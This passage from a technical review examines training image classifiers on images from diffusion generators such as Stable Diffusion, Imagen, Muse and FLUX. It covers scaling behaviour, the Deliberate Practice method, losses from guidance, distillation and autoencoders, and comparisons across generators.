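| Stable Diffusion, class names, scale 2 | 22.3% | 33.8% | 39.1% | 44.3% | 44.9% | 46.0% | 0.12 |
| Stable Diffusion, 80 templates, scale 2 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 40.4% | 47.4% | 48.7% | 49.6% | 0.14 |
| Stable Diffusion, captions, scale 2 | 22.5% | 36.7% | 45.3% | 52.7% | 54.2% | 55.0% | 0.17 |
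| Muse, captions | 23.4% | 36.4% | 44.1% | 50.3% | 51.0% | – | 0.15 |
| Imagen, captions | 29.1% | 42.4% | 51.1% | 57.6% | 58.7% | – | 0.18 |

With 125,000 images, or 125 per class, the four Stable Diffusion recipes are within three points of each other in accuracy. At 64 million, the best is 28 points ahead of the worst. Guidance and prompts therefore matter more as the set grows, presumably because a recipe with little variety soon produces repetitive images, and a comparison on a small set can easily miss this. Imagen, by contrast, is already more than six points ahead of Stable Diffusion with captions at the smallest size, and its accuracy grows at nearly the same rate.

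The table also shows roughly how many generated images it takes to match a given number of photographs. Training on one million Stable Diffusion images generated from captions gave 45.3% accuracy, about the same as training on 250,000 photographs (45.1%). Half a million photographs gave 55.7%, which even 64 million of these generated images did not reach. Fan and colleagues point out that extra generated images are thus most useful to somebody who has fewer than about half a million photographs.

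They attribute part of the difference in slope to how ImageNet was built. Its training and validation photographs went through the same selection, so every additional training photograph comes from the distribution on which the classifier is tested.

### The bend near 4 million images

Past about 4 million images, the loss falls more slowly than the power law predicts. In Askari-Hemmat and colleagues' comparison, with class names as prompts and a guidance scale of 2, accuracy on the ImageNet validation photographs rose from about 50% with 2 million images to 54% with 64 million, 32 times as many.

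Fan and colleagues suspect the classifier is too small. The power law assumes a network with enough capacity to fit its training set, and a ViT-B may not have enough for so many images. They therefore trained a larger network, ViT-L, on the best Stable Diffusion and Imagen recipes. Its loss was lower and stayed close to a straight line up to 8 million images, so the larger network moved the bend, but only slightly.

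Capacity is probably not the whole explanation. The theory in the first section implies that more images cannot remove the error caused by a difference between generated images and photographs. A simple way to include this is to add a floor to the power law:

$$L_D = L_\infty + c\,D^{-\kappa}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited generated images. The slope on the logarithmic plot is then no longer constant:

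$$k_{\text{measured}} = \kappa\left(1 - \frac{L_\infty}{L_D}\right)$$

If $\kappa = 0.3$ and half of the current loss is the floor, the measured $k$ is only 0.15, and it keeps shrinking as $D$ grows. A floor can therefore cause both a low $k$ and a later bend. The ViT-L runs cannot settle this because they end at 8 million images, where a floor might still have little visible effect.

The training schedule may contribute too. Fan and colleagues trained for 95,000 steps on 1 million images and 285,000 steps on 4 million, increasing the number of steps with the logarithm of the dataset size. A classifier trained on 64 million images therefore processed each one far fewer times than a classifier trained on 1 million.

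### Classes that do not improve

An average over 1,000 classes hides large differences between them. Using Stable Diffusion with captions at a guidance scale of 2, Fan and colleagues calculated $k$ for each class separately and plotted it against the class's loss at 1.3 million images. They distinguish three groups:

- "Easy" classes have a low loss from the start and improve further with more images.
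- "Scaling" classes start badly but improve a great deal.
- "Poor" classes start badly and hardly improve.

For some of the scaling classes, training on generated images gave higher accuracy than training on photographs. For "bighorn sheep" and "spotlight", generated images were ahead with fewer than a million training images in total, and their advantage grew as more were added. "Sweatshirt" scaled well with all three generators.

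Classes with higher recognisability tended to have a higher $k$. When Fan and colleagues sorted the classes into ten groups by $k$, average recognisability rose steadily from the lowest group to the highest, while average diversity rose and then fell. Across individual classes, diversity had almost no correlation with $k$, and FID had almost none either, even with 1,300 images per class. Low diversity was clearly harmful, however, when whole recipes were compared. Within one good recipe, the classes apparently differ more in whether the generator can produce recognisable images of them than in how varied those images are.

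Fan and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is a set of concepts that the generators cannot render correctly. Sariyildiz and colleagues had already suspected that the concepts a generator can reliably reproduce limit the classifier's quality. In the classes that generators render poorly, each new image repeats the same mistake, so adding images reinforces it instead of averaging it out.

The lists of the 40 poorest classes for each generator support this conclusion. Nineteen classes are on both the Stable Diffusion and Imagen lists, when one or two would be expected by chance. Five are on all three lists: the European green lizard, the night snake, the eastern hog-nosed snake, the tape player and the space bar of a keyboard. But other gaps are specific to one generator, and a different generator could fill some of them. Nineteen of Muse's 40 poorest classes are dog breeds, compared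 with six of Stable Diffusion's and none of Imagen's.

Some of the failures come from things that the generator cannot draw, and others from ImageNet's unusual use of a name. Stable Diffusion's list includes "tiger cat", where many of the photographs show tigers, and "canoe", where all the validation photographs show kayaks. Even if a generator could draw perfect canoes, the classifier would still fail on this class. Recognisability doesn't separate the two causes, because the classifier that measures it learned its labels from ImageNet.

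### Training on captions instead of labels

Fan and colleagues repeated the experiment with CLIP, which trains on captioned images instead of images with class labels. CLIP can then classify a photograph by comparing it with a short text naming each class.

LAION-400M is a set of image-text pairs from the web, of which 371 million were still available. Fan and colleagues trained one series of CLIP models on the original images and another on images that Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions at a guidance scale of 1.5. The table gives the models' accuracy on ImageNet photographs.

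| Captions | Generated images | Original images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.1% | 3.8% | +0.3 |
| 4 million | 19.8% | 21.7% | −1.9 |
| 16 million | 37.7% | 43.8% | −6.1 |
| 64 million | 48.0% | 55.1% | −7.1 |
| 371 million | 55.7% | 66.8% | −11.1 |

When models were trained on captioned images, the power law held up to about 64 million images, compared with 4 million in supervised training, and the slope for generated images was only a little lower than for real ones. It still took 371 million captioned generated images, almost six times as many, to reach about the same accuracy as 64 million real ones. In supervised training, no number of Stable Diffusion images that Fan and colleagues tried matched the accuracy from half a million photographs.

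One probable reason is that the originals have less of an advantage here. They come from the web, as did Stable Diffusion's training images, and nobody selected them to match ImageNet's classes. Web captions also often describe their images badly, whereas a generated image is at least made from its caption. And because every caption is a new prompt, the prompts are more varied than a list of 1,000 class names.

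The gap also depends on the test. At 371 million captions, it averaged 16.9 points over 15 other classification tasks (48.8% against 65.7%) and was 42 points on CIFAR-10.

### Deliberate Practice

All the sets so far are static, meaning that the researchers generate every image before training starts. Many of these images add little, because the classifier already handles others like them. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues call their alternative, mentioned in the previous section, Deliberate Practice. It adds images during training, as follows:

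1. Generate a starting set from the class names with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and begin training the classifier.
2. Check its accuracy on real validation photographs at regular intervals.
3. When accuracy has stopped improving for a set number of checks (the "patience"), generate a new batch of images about which the classifier is uncertain.
4. Add the batch to the training set and continue, drawing evenly from old and new images.
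5. Near the end, stop adding images and lower the learning rate.

The patience has to increase as the set grows, because at 1.3 million images, a patience that worked at the start would trigger a new batch before the classifier had trained on every existing image once.

Entropy measures the classifier's uncertainty about an image $x$:

$$H(f(x)) = -\sum_y f(y\mid x)\,\log f(y\mid x)$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $y$. Entropy is 0 if the classifier gives all the probability to one class, 0.69 if it splits the probability evenly between two classes, and 6.9 if it splits it evenly among all 1,000.

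The difficulty is that the classifier needs a finished image, while the generator has to be steered when the latent is still noisy. Rearranging the noise formula from the first section gives an estimate of the finished latent at any step:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Decoded into an image $\hat x_0$, the estimate is blurry, but colours and shapes are already visible. The sampler then follows the direction

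$$\nabla_{z_t}\log q(z_t\mid t_y) \;+\; \omega\,\nabla_{z_t} H(f(\hat x_0))$$

The first term steers generation towards likely images for the prompt. The second steers it towards images that confuse the classifier, and $\omega$ sets its strength, with $\omega = 0$ giving ordinary generation. In an idealised form, this amounts to sampling from the generator's distribution after multiplying each image's probability by a factor that grows with the entropy of the classifier's prediction.

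The same result is possible by generating a huge pool of images and keeping only those with the highest entropy. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues compared this approach with steering on ImageNet-100 by adding 130,000 difficult images to 130,000 ordinary ones. Without steering, they generated up to 2.4 million images to choose from. A steered image takes 1.82 times as long to generate as an ordinary one, but steering still used about a fifth as much compute for similar accuracy because it discards nothing. Both approaches stopped helping when the selection became too extreme, probably because many of the highest-entropy images are simply wrong.

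### Why difficult examples should help

On a line with two classes that meet at 0, an example at 0.1 narrows down the position of the boundary much more than an example at 5. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues analyze a version of this idea in many dimensions. Their examples $x$ are random Gaussian vectors, and the true label is the sign of $w_0^\top x$, so $w_0$ defines the boundary. They keep only the examples with $|w_s^\top x| \le \xi$, which lie close to the boundary defined by a second vector $w_s$, and train a linear classifier $\hat w$ on them.

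When the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow in a fixed proportion, the test error approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m_0}{\sqrt{\nu_0-m_0^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Up to a common rescaling, $m_0$ is the average margin $y\,x^\top\hat w$ by which the classifier gets a test example right, and $\nu_0$ is the average of its square. The fraction compares the average margin with its spread. A value of 1 means an error of 16%, and a value of 2 means 2.3%. The selection rule affects the error only through these two quantities, which depend, among other things, on the angle between $w_s$ and $w_0$.

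For 512 dimensions, the formula predicts that keeping only the difficult examples gives higher accuracy for the same number of training examples, until the selection becomes too strict. It also suggests why the selection has to change during training. If $w_s$ stays fixed while $\hat w$ moves, examples that are difficult for $w_s$ may stop being difficult for $\hat w$.

Experiments on ImageNet-100 support this last point. Earlier in training, the classifier would have made fewer errors on the images it got wrong when they were added to the training set. For "school bus", early batches had odd colours and grey tones, and later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints.

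However, the theory leaves out the problem that Fan and colleagues identified. In the model, every label is correct and the training examples come from the same distribution as the test examples. A generated image can be difficult because it shows a whippet from an unusual angle or because it does not show a whippet, and entropy is high in both cases.

### How much data Deliberate Practice saves

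In the controlled comparison, every ViT-B trained for the same number of steps (100,000 on ImageNet-1K), and only the generated images differed.

| Generated images (ImageNet-1K) | Static set | Deliberate Practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 million | 39.3% | 42.6% |
| 0.65 million | 42.5% | 47.9% |
| 1.3 million | 44.1% | 50.2% |
| 13 million | 45.6% | 51.2% |

Training on 640,000 images from Deliberate Practice gave higher accuracy than training on the static set of 13 million, which is about 20 times larger. On ImageNet-100, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues report that Deliberate Practice needed 7.5 times fewer images, with 400,000 matching 3 million static ones. Their detailed results suggest an even larger reduction, since 128,000 images from Deliberate Practice gave 62.68% accuracy and 4 million static images gave 62.32%.

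A control shows that the choice of images accounts for the gain in accuracy. Adding images in batches with $\omega$ set to 0 gave 61.58% accuracy on ImageNet-100, compared with 68.04% at $\omega = 0.05$.

Deliberate Practice gives higher accuracy than a static set, but accuracy still levels off as the number of images grows. Going from 1.3 million to 13 million images added 1.0 point with Deliberate Practice and 1.5 points with the static set. The fixed number of training steps probably explains part of the plateau, since the model sees each image fewer times when the set is larger. Another likely reason is that steering only selects among the images the generator can already make, and cannot add a concept that the generator lacks.

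With longer training and a lower guidance scale, the scores were higher and more comparable with earlier work:

| Training images | Number | Accuracy on validation photographs |
|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet-100** | | |
| Sariyildiz and colleagues, static | 6.5 million | 73.3% |
| Deliberate Practice | 1.9 million | 74.3% |
| Photographs | 0.13 million | 88.5% |
| **ImageNet-1K** | | |
| Fan and colleagues, class names, static | 64 million | 54% |
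| Deliberate Practice | 6.5 million | 54.1% |
| Deliberate Practice | 9.1 million | 55.1% |
| Photographs | 1.3 million | 82.6% |

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues report 3.4 times fewer images on ImageNet-100 and eight times fewer on ImageNet-1K, although the 6.5 million and 64 million in the table differ by a factor of about ten. These figures are less reliable than the controlled ones because the studies differ in more than the images. For example, Sariyildiz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 rather than a ViT-B.

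Askari-Hemmat and colleagues used validation photographs to decide when to add images, which could inflate accuracy on those photographs. To check, they tested the classifiers on ImageNet's real training photographs, which they had not used for anything else. Accuracy was slightly higher on these (55.73% for the set of 9.1 million generated images), so the validation scores are not inflated. Classifiers trained on real photographs still score more than 27 points higher on ImageNet-1K.

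### Limits on the useful supply

*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on real images of injuries had 11% to 45% higher recall on hand-picked generated images than on real ones. The generated images were therefore too easy to add much, which supports the premise of Deliberate Practice. *UtilGen* (2025), a method that adapts generation to the classification task, reports that a ResNet-50 kept improving as the generated set grew from one to five times the original size. That is still within the range where Sariyildiz and colleagues saw large gains without such adaptation.

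How long accuracy keeps rising as generated images are added seems to depend on how varied the images are. In *CLUE* (2025), researchers trained classifiers on generated sets 2 to 10 times the size of a three-class dataset of 2,700 images. Scaling improved performance by 4.68% with the most diverse version of their generator, but with too little diversity there was no clear relation between the number of images and performance.

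Prompts are one source of that variety, but the supply of different prompts can run out. Adamkiewicz and colleagues varied the number of images per class for several generators, using either class names or captions of real photographs as prompts. For newer generators such as Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-schnell, accuracy grew much faster with the number of images when the prompts were captions. When they used only 100 captions per class and generated five images from each, these generators also lost more accuracy than those that do well with class names. But Lei and colleagues, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, lost less than a point of accuracy with a tenth as many captions. A generator that follows its prompt closely makes similar images from the same caption, so it could keep making useful images indefinitely only if it kept getting different captions.

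Computing time is another limit. At the speed reported for ImageNet-100, more than 73 hours per copy of the dataset on one graphics processor, generating 64 million images would take about four years. Deliberate Practice uses 6.5 million images, and even if each took 1.82 times as long to generate, the total would be less than a fifth of that time. Distilled generators are faster still because they need only a few denoising steps, but their images can train weaker classifiers, a problem that *Fast and Useful* (2026) tries to solve by adapting such generators.

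## Newer image generators compared as sources of training data

Most of the results so far come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which date from 2022. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on images from thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025. Images from the newer generators mostly produced worse classifiers, even though these generators make more realistic images and follow prompts more closely.

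### Thirteen generators, one recipe

Each generator made 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes. The guidance scale was always 2.0, and the prompt in the main comparison was only the class name. Most generators took 50 denoising steps, but three distilled generators, which are trained to imitate a slower model in fewer steps, took four. SDXL generated images at 1024 by 1024 pixels and the others at 512 by 512, and the researchers shrank every image to 256 by 256.

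A separate ResNet-50 was trained on each set for 80 epochs, then tested on 10,000 validation photographs, 50 per class, and on new images from the generator that had made its training set.

| Training images | Year | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on the same generator's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
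| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| SDXL-Turbo (distilled) | 2023 | 10.3% | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo (distilled) | 2024 | 15.0% | 97.6% |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| FLUX.1-schnell (distilled) | 2024 | 16.1% | 94.4% |
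| Lumina Image 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

Images from the oldest generator trained the best classifier and images from the newest trained the worst, but the decline between them is uneven. Stable Diffusion 3.0 beat both 2.1 and SDXL by nine points, and Lumina Image 2.0 beat the older FLUX.1-dev. Within the 3.5 release, the Medium model beat the Large one by almost eleven points. With 10,000 test photographs, the sampling error is at most about half a point, so these reversals are too large to be explained by it.

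Part of the downward trend comes from distillation. The distilled versions of SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev scored 20, 13 and 3 points below the originals, respectively. But even without the three distilled models, scores fall from 45.5% to 9.9%.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared these accuracies with two measures of how well a generator follows its prompt. GenEval checks whether an image has the requested objects in the right number, colour and position, and CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how well the image matches the text. Newer generators scored higher on both, but when the prompts were class names, classifiers trained on images from higher-scoring generators tended to be less accurate on photographs. The pattern was the same for three other kinds of classifier besides the ResNet-50.

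The decline also appeared in object detection (drawing a box around each object) and segmentation (marking its exact pixels). The researchers used the model SAM 3 to label their existing images for these tasks. On real photographs, average precision, the usual score for detection, was 20.2 after training on photographs, 11.9 after training on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images and 3.1 after training on Qwen-Image images. The detector trained on Qwen-Image images scored 69.5 on that generator's own pictures. All the networks had been trained on ImageNet photographs beforehand, so a lack of earlier training on real images cannot explain the result.

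### Why the two accuracies move apart

The last column of the table shows that the classifiers did learn from their training images. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures got 97.9% of new Qwen-Image pictures right, whereas a badly trained network would fail on these too. The rank correlation between the two accuracy columns is −0.77.

A classifier trained on images from a generator with little variety can do well on new generated images but poorly on real photographs. Suppose that every generated koala sits in the middle of the frame in front of blurred green leaves, and every dugong (a sea mammal) floats in clear blue water. A classifier can then separate the two classes perfectly by background colour alone, and its accuracy on new images from the same generator is close to 100%. But a photograph of a koala on a road or in somebody's arms has neither background, and the classifier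 has not had to learn what the animal looks like. The sample images that Adamkiewicz and colleagues show fit this account, since newer generators tend to centre the object and show it clearly against a blurry or plain background.

Accuracy on a generator's own images can be high even when their labels are wrong, as in the earlier example of the butterflies generated for "papillon". Adamkiewicz and colleagues therefore also measured real-to-generated accuracy. With class-name prompts, it was high compared with generated-to-real accuracy, so most of the images seem to show their class.

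*Fast and Useful* measures this gap for newer generators. The researchers generated 500 images for each ImageNet-100 class, using eight simple prompts such as "a close-up photo of a" followed by the class name. They measured how many of these images a ResNet-50 trained on photographs recognised, then trained a new ResNet-50 on the generated images. The table also gives recall as a measure of diversity.

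| Generated images | Recognised by a photograph-trained classifier | Recall | Accuracy on photographs after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, no guidance | 60% | 0.331 | 49.8% |
| SD-Turbo, its distilled version | 88% | 0.017 | 18.3% |
| FLUX.2-klein base, no guidance | 61% | 0.492 | 45.1% |
| FLUX.2-klein, its distilled version | 83% | 0.009 | 17.1% |
| Z-Image, no guidance | 69% | 0.386 | 45.6% |
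| Z-Image-Turbo, its distilled version | 89% | 0.003 | 14.0% |

In each pair, the images that a classifier trained on photographs recognised more often were much worse for training. Their recall is close to zero, meaning they reproduce almost none of the variety in the photographs.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues used density and coverage instead, and their results suggest two different faults. Many of the weak generators had high density, a sign that their images had collapsed into a few tight groups. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 had low density and low coverage, so their images lay away from the photographs but were not especially crowded. This may be why Stable Diffusion 2.1 does badly in the main table but lacks the collapsed generators' near-perfect accuracy on their own images.

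The score that best predicts accuracy depends on the collection of images. *Fast and Useful* ranked 186 sets of generated images from several families of generators. Within families, recall had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy on photographs. Coverage, computed from the same features, reached only 0.30, and recognisability and an automatic aesthetic score were both negatively correlated with accuracy. Recall may do well here because its balls surround the generated images, so when these images are nearly identical, the balls shrink and contain few photographs. Recall's correlation was only 0.20 within the SDXL family, so it can't replace training a classifier either.

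### Shape and texture

The low scores could come from a collapse in variety, but also from small errors in the generated images that people overlook and classifiers pick up. To find out where such errors lie, Adamkiewicz and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from both the generated images and the photographs. If removing it narrows the gap between a classifier trained on generated images and one trained on photographs, that information was probably part of the problem.

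To isolate shape, they turned every image into a depth map using Depth Anything V2, a model that estimates how far away each part of a scene is. A depth map of a teapot shows the spout and handle but not the colour or glaze. They then trained and tested a ResNet-50 on depth maps alone.

For texture, they trained a BagNet, a network that processes an image only in patches of 9 by 9 pixels. In an image 256 pixels wide, such a patch might contain some fur or part of a brick but never a whole ear or window. The network combines information from all the patches, so it can learn which textures go with a class but not how the parts fit together.

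The accuracy gap between training on generated images and training on photographs was narrower with depth maps than with full images, and much wider with patches. This held for all the generators, whether the prompts were class names or captions. Removing information lowers the accuracy that photographs can reach, which could shrink the gap by itself. But both tests remove a lot of information and they changed the gap in opposite directions, so this effect cannot explain the difference between them.

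The generators therefore get the overall form of objects mostly right but their surfaces mostly wrong. It is less certain that worsening textures cause the decline over time. Generators whose images gave better accuracy in the ordinary test did better in both the depth test and the patch test. A loss of variety would also lower the texture score, even if every patch were realistic, because a generator that keeps producing nearly the same koala keeps producing the same fur.

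### High and low frequencies

A related test splits each image by spatial frequency. Low frequencies are the broad changes in brightness and colour across a picture, and high frequencies are the edges, hairs and grain. In natural photographs, the strength of the pattern at frequency $f$ falls off roughly as a power,

$$S(f) \propto f^{-\alpha}$$

and earlier research had found that images from diffusion models depart from this rule, often with too much high-frequency content. Networks like ResNet-50 rely heavily on high frequencies, so such errors could mislead them.

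Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on images with only the low frequencies (low-pass) or only the high ones (high-pass), but they seem to have described the filters the wrong way round. They write that the high-pass images keep frequencies up to 0.2 times the Nyquist frequency, the finest pattern that a grid of pixels can hold, and that the low-pass images keep those above 0.8 times. The results are best read with the usual meanings of the names, because the prediction that low-pass filtering should remove the faulty part of the spectrum only makes sense that way. The exact cut-offs remain uncertain. If the names are swapped, the high-pass images contain only the finest fifth of the frequency range, but if the inequality signs are reversed, they contain everything except the coarsest fifth.

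Accuracy on low-pass images closely followed accuracy on the full images. The gap between generated images and photographs was larger on high-pass images, and for the generators that did best overall it was especially large relative to the low-pass gap. So poor fine detail looks more like a weakness that all these generators share than the reason some do worse than others.

In *Fast and Useful*, the share of high-frequency content had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.01) across the 186 sets of images. This is compatible with the filtering results, because the share measures only how much fine detail an image has, not whether that detail is realistic. It does suggest that a good generator can't be identified from its frequency spectrum.

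### The cost of the autoencoder

The autoencoder is one source of damaged detail, and its effect is easy to isolate. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compressed and decompressed the real training photographs with the autoencoders of three generators, without generating any images. They trained classifiers on the reconstructed photographs and tested them on unaltered ones.

| Training photographs | Full images | High frequencies only | Low frequencies only |
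|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.0% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder | 70.5% | 37.6% | 63.1% |
| Through SDXL's autoencoder | 69.7% | 37.1% | 62.8% |
| Through FLUX's autoencoder | 70.6% | 37.7% | 63.4% |

The round trip lowered accuracy by two to three points on full images and by about fourteen on high frequencies alone. A classifier given the whole image can evidently use other information to make up for most of the lost detail. Ravuri and Vinyals had found a similar loss with VQ-VAE-2.

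Compression by the autoencoder accounts for about a tenth of the 27.5-point gap between Stable Diffusion 1.5 images and photographs, and for none of the difference between generators. Photographs that went through the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX were equally useful for training, but images generated by the two differed by 26 points. Even so, a better denoiser would not remove the loss from compression. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found the same problem when training generators. A model that works directly on pixels, trained on images from a latent model, inherited the errors of the latent model and its decoder. Adding high-quality real images to the training set corrected some of these errors.

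### What detailed captions repair

Adamkiewicz and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions as prompts. Each prompt gave the class name, followed by a two- or three-sentence description of a real training photograph that covered the foreground, the background and all visible objects. The captions raised accuracy, especially for the newer generators that had done badly with class names. They also increased coverage but reduced density.

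Newer generators depend more on captions because they follow prompts more closely. If a generator makes nearly the same picture every time it receives the prompt "koala", it needs different prompts to produce varied images. A generator that follows prompts well will include the details given in the captions.

The *Fast and Useful* experiments compared the simple templates with five-to-six-sentence captions of real photographs and with descriptions that a language model wrote from the class name and some hints about scene and viewpoint, without using any photographs. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100 photographs. Training on 500 real photographs per class gave 77.1%.

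| Generator | Templates | Descriptions written without photographs | Captions of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, guidance 2 | 52.1% | 50.2% | 57.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, guidance 2 | 49.5% | 50.3% | 57.2% |
| FLUX.2-klein base, no guidance | 45.1% | 42.9% | 63.0% |
| FLUX.2-klein, distilled | 17.1% | 37.9% | 55.0% |

The order of the generators reverses when the prompts are captions instead of templates. FLUX.2-klein's base model, from 2026, was seven points behind Stable Diffusion 1.5 with templates but almost six points ahead with captions. The newer model can therefore produce more useful training images than the old one, but it needs detailed prompts.

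The descriptions written without photographs more than doubled the accuracy of the distilled model, whose images had almost no variety. They did little or nothing for the other three models, whose images already varied a good deal. Lei and colleagues had seen the same pattern with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Adamkiewicz and colleagues therefore call captions of real photographs a best case.

Captions clearly improved the depth and low-frequency results but only slightly improved the texture and high-frequency results. A caption can specify a man in a yellow life jacket on a dock, but it can hardly specify the weave of the jacket. Adamkiewicz and colleagues think the gap that remains with captions comes mainly from generated images that are unlike the real photographs, and no longer from images that are too similar to one another.

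### One guidance scale for every generator

The main weakness of the thirteen-generator comparison is that it used only one guidance scale. Adamkiewicz and colleagues chose 2.0 because it had worked in earlier studies, including that of Sariyildiz and colleagues, who arrived at this value using Stable Diffusion 1.4. The setting may therefore suit the oldest generator in the comparison better than the others. *Fast and Useful* tested several guidance scales for each generator, again with templates on ImageNet-100.

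| Generator | Accuracy at a high guidance scale | Accuracy at the best scale tested |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.9% (scale 7.5) | 52.1% (scale 2) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 30.0% (scale 7.5) | 49.8% (no guidance) |
| SDXL | 28.6% (scale 5) | 32.0% (scale 2) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 21.1% (scale 3.5) | 44.9% (no guidance) |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12.6% (scale 3.5) | 30.6% (scale 1) |
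| Z-Image | 17.6% (default) | 45.6% (no guidance) |
| FLUX.2-klein base | 23.6% (scale 4) | 45.1% (no guidance) |

Every generator improved with less guidance, and most of the newer ones improved by more than 20 points. At a guidance scale of 2, FLUX.2-klein's base model reached 34.8%, 17 points behind Stable Diffusion 1.5. Without guidance it was 7 points behind, so the shared setting of 2 would have produced more than half of its apparent decline. The guidance scale also works differently across models. FLUX.1-dev takes the scale as an input and imitates the effect of guidance instead of computing two predictions and combining them, so a user cannot switch guidance off in the ordinary way.

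Some of the decline remains after this correction. No newer generator in the table matched Stable Diffusion 1.5 with simple prompts, and SDXL and FLUX.1-dev were about 20 points behind at their best settings. In a full-size test with 1,281 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Stable Diffusion 2.1 without guidance gave 44.1% and FLUX.2-klein's base model 37.2%.

The two studies disagree about Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was 15 points behind version 1.5 in the comparison by Adamkiewicz and colleagues but less than 3 points behind in *Fast and Useful* at the same guidance scale. The studies used different classes and different prompts, with one asking for a photo and the other giving only the class name. Adamkiewicz and colleagues noticed that SDXL drifts towards art-like pictures when the prompt doesn't specify a style, and other generators may do so too. The classifier's training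 recipe also matters. In *Fast and Useful*, FLUX.2-klein's base model was behind Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the study's own recipe but slightly ahead (41.1% against 39.7%) with the recipe of Adamkiewicz and colleagues. Differences of a few points between generators are therefore not reliable, but distilled generators scored low with every recipe and classifier tested in that study.

### Where the variety goes

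Guidance does most of its harm in the early steps of generation. When the researchers applied guidance to FLUX.2-klein's base model during only the first 10 of 50 steps, the classifier lost 17.5 points, compared with 21.4 when they applied it throughout. Guidance after step 20 caused no loss. The early steps, when the latent is still mostly noise, decide the layout of the picture. Later steps fill in the details, so if guidance has already put every koala in the same pose, they cannot undo that.

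Distilled generators make these early decisions in one or two large steps. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) describes how different random starts can then lead to very similar images for the same prompt, even if the model's images still vary across prompts. In *It's Never Too Late* (2026), Harrington, Koepke and colleagues show this for SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1-schnell, two of the weak generators in the main table, and recover some variety by optimising the starting noise.

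*Fast and Useful* tests the explanation by repairing only the beginning. The distilled FLUX.2-klein makes an image in four steps. Letting the unguided base model take the first two raised classifier accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 17.1% to 39.9%. The researchers then trained a small add-on to the distilled model:

1. Run the unguided base model from a given noise and prompt, and save the half-finished latent at an intermediate noise level.
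2. Train the add-on so that the distilled model jumps from the same noise to that latent in a single step.
3. At generation time, use the add-on for the first step only and let the unchanged distilled model finish the image.

This gave 43.8%, close to the base model's 45.1%, with two steps per image instead of four. When they trained the add-on to reach a latent from the base model at its default guidance, accuracy was only 20.1%. On the full ImageNet-1K, the add-on raised accuracy from 8.4% to 34.2%. Without it, the distilled model gave 8.4% with either 100 or 1,281 images per class.

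Developers may also narrow a generator's output when they train it on human preferences. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) explains why. In such training, a reward model scores each image separately. Suppose that a generator can make several kinds of picture for a prompt, that kind $k$ earns an average reward $\bar r_k$, and that the generator gives it a share $w_k$ of its output. The expected reward is

$$\sum_k w_k\,\bar r_k$$

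and it is highest when the best-scoring kind gets the whole share, however small its lead. Nothing in the score rewards a generator for making different images.

How much this contributed to the decline is unclear, because the thirteen generators differ in many ways, including their training data, size and text encoders. In one direct comparison, SRPO, a version of FLUX.1-dev with further training of this general kind, did better than FLUX.1-dev itself, with 15.7% on ImageNet-100 against 12.6%. Still, the trade-off is familiar to people who train on generated images. Dall'Asen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Utility of Synthetic Images through Chamfer Guidance*, also write that recent gains in image quality have come at the expense of diversity.

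### Classes and generators outside the comparison

The 200 classes in the main comparison are easier to tell apart than ImageNet as a whole. Only six (3%) are dog breeds, compared with 12% of ImageNet-1K. Classes that differ in small details might change the order of the generators, and the available evidence suggests that they would hurt the newer ones more. *Fast and Useful* also trained classifiers on generated images of specific car models. Images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 without guidance gave 69.6% accuracy on photographs, while images from FLUX.2-klein's base model gave 33.7%. The gap was 18 points for cat and dog breeds and 7.5 points for food dishes.

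Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested no closed generators, which they consider less useful because few researchers can generate images with them at scale. Older results from Google's Imagen suggest that closed models have similar weaknesses. Azizi and colleagues got very poor classifiers by training on images generated from short text prompts for each class, and suspected that Imagen's high guidance was one cause. At low guidance, however, Fan and colleagues got better classifiers from Imagen than from Stable Diffusion.

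## What real photographs add: fine-tuning, mixing and retrieval

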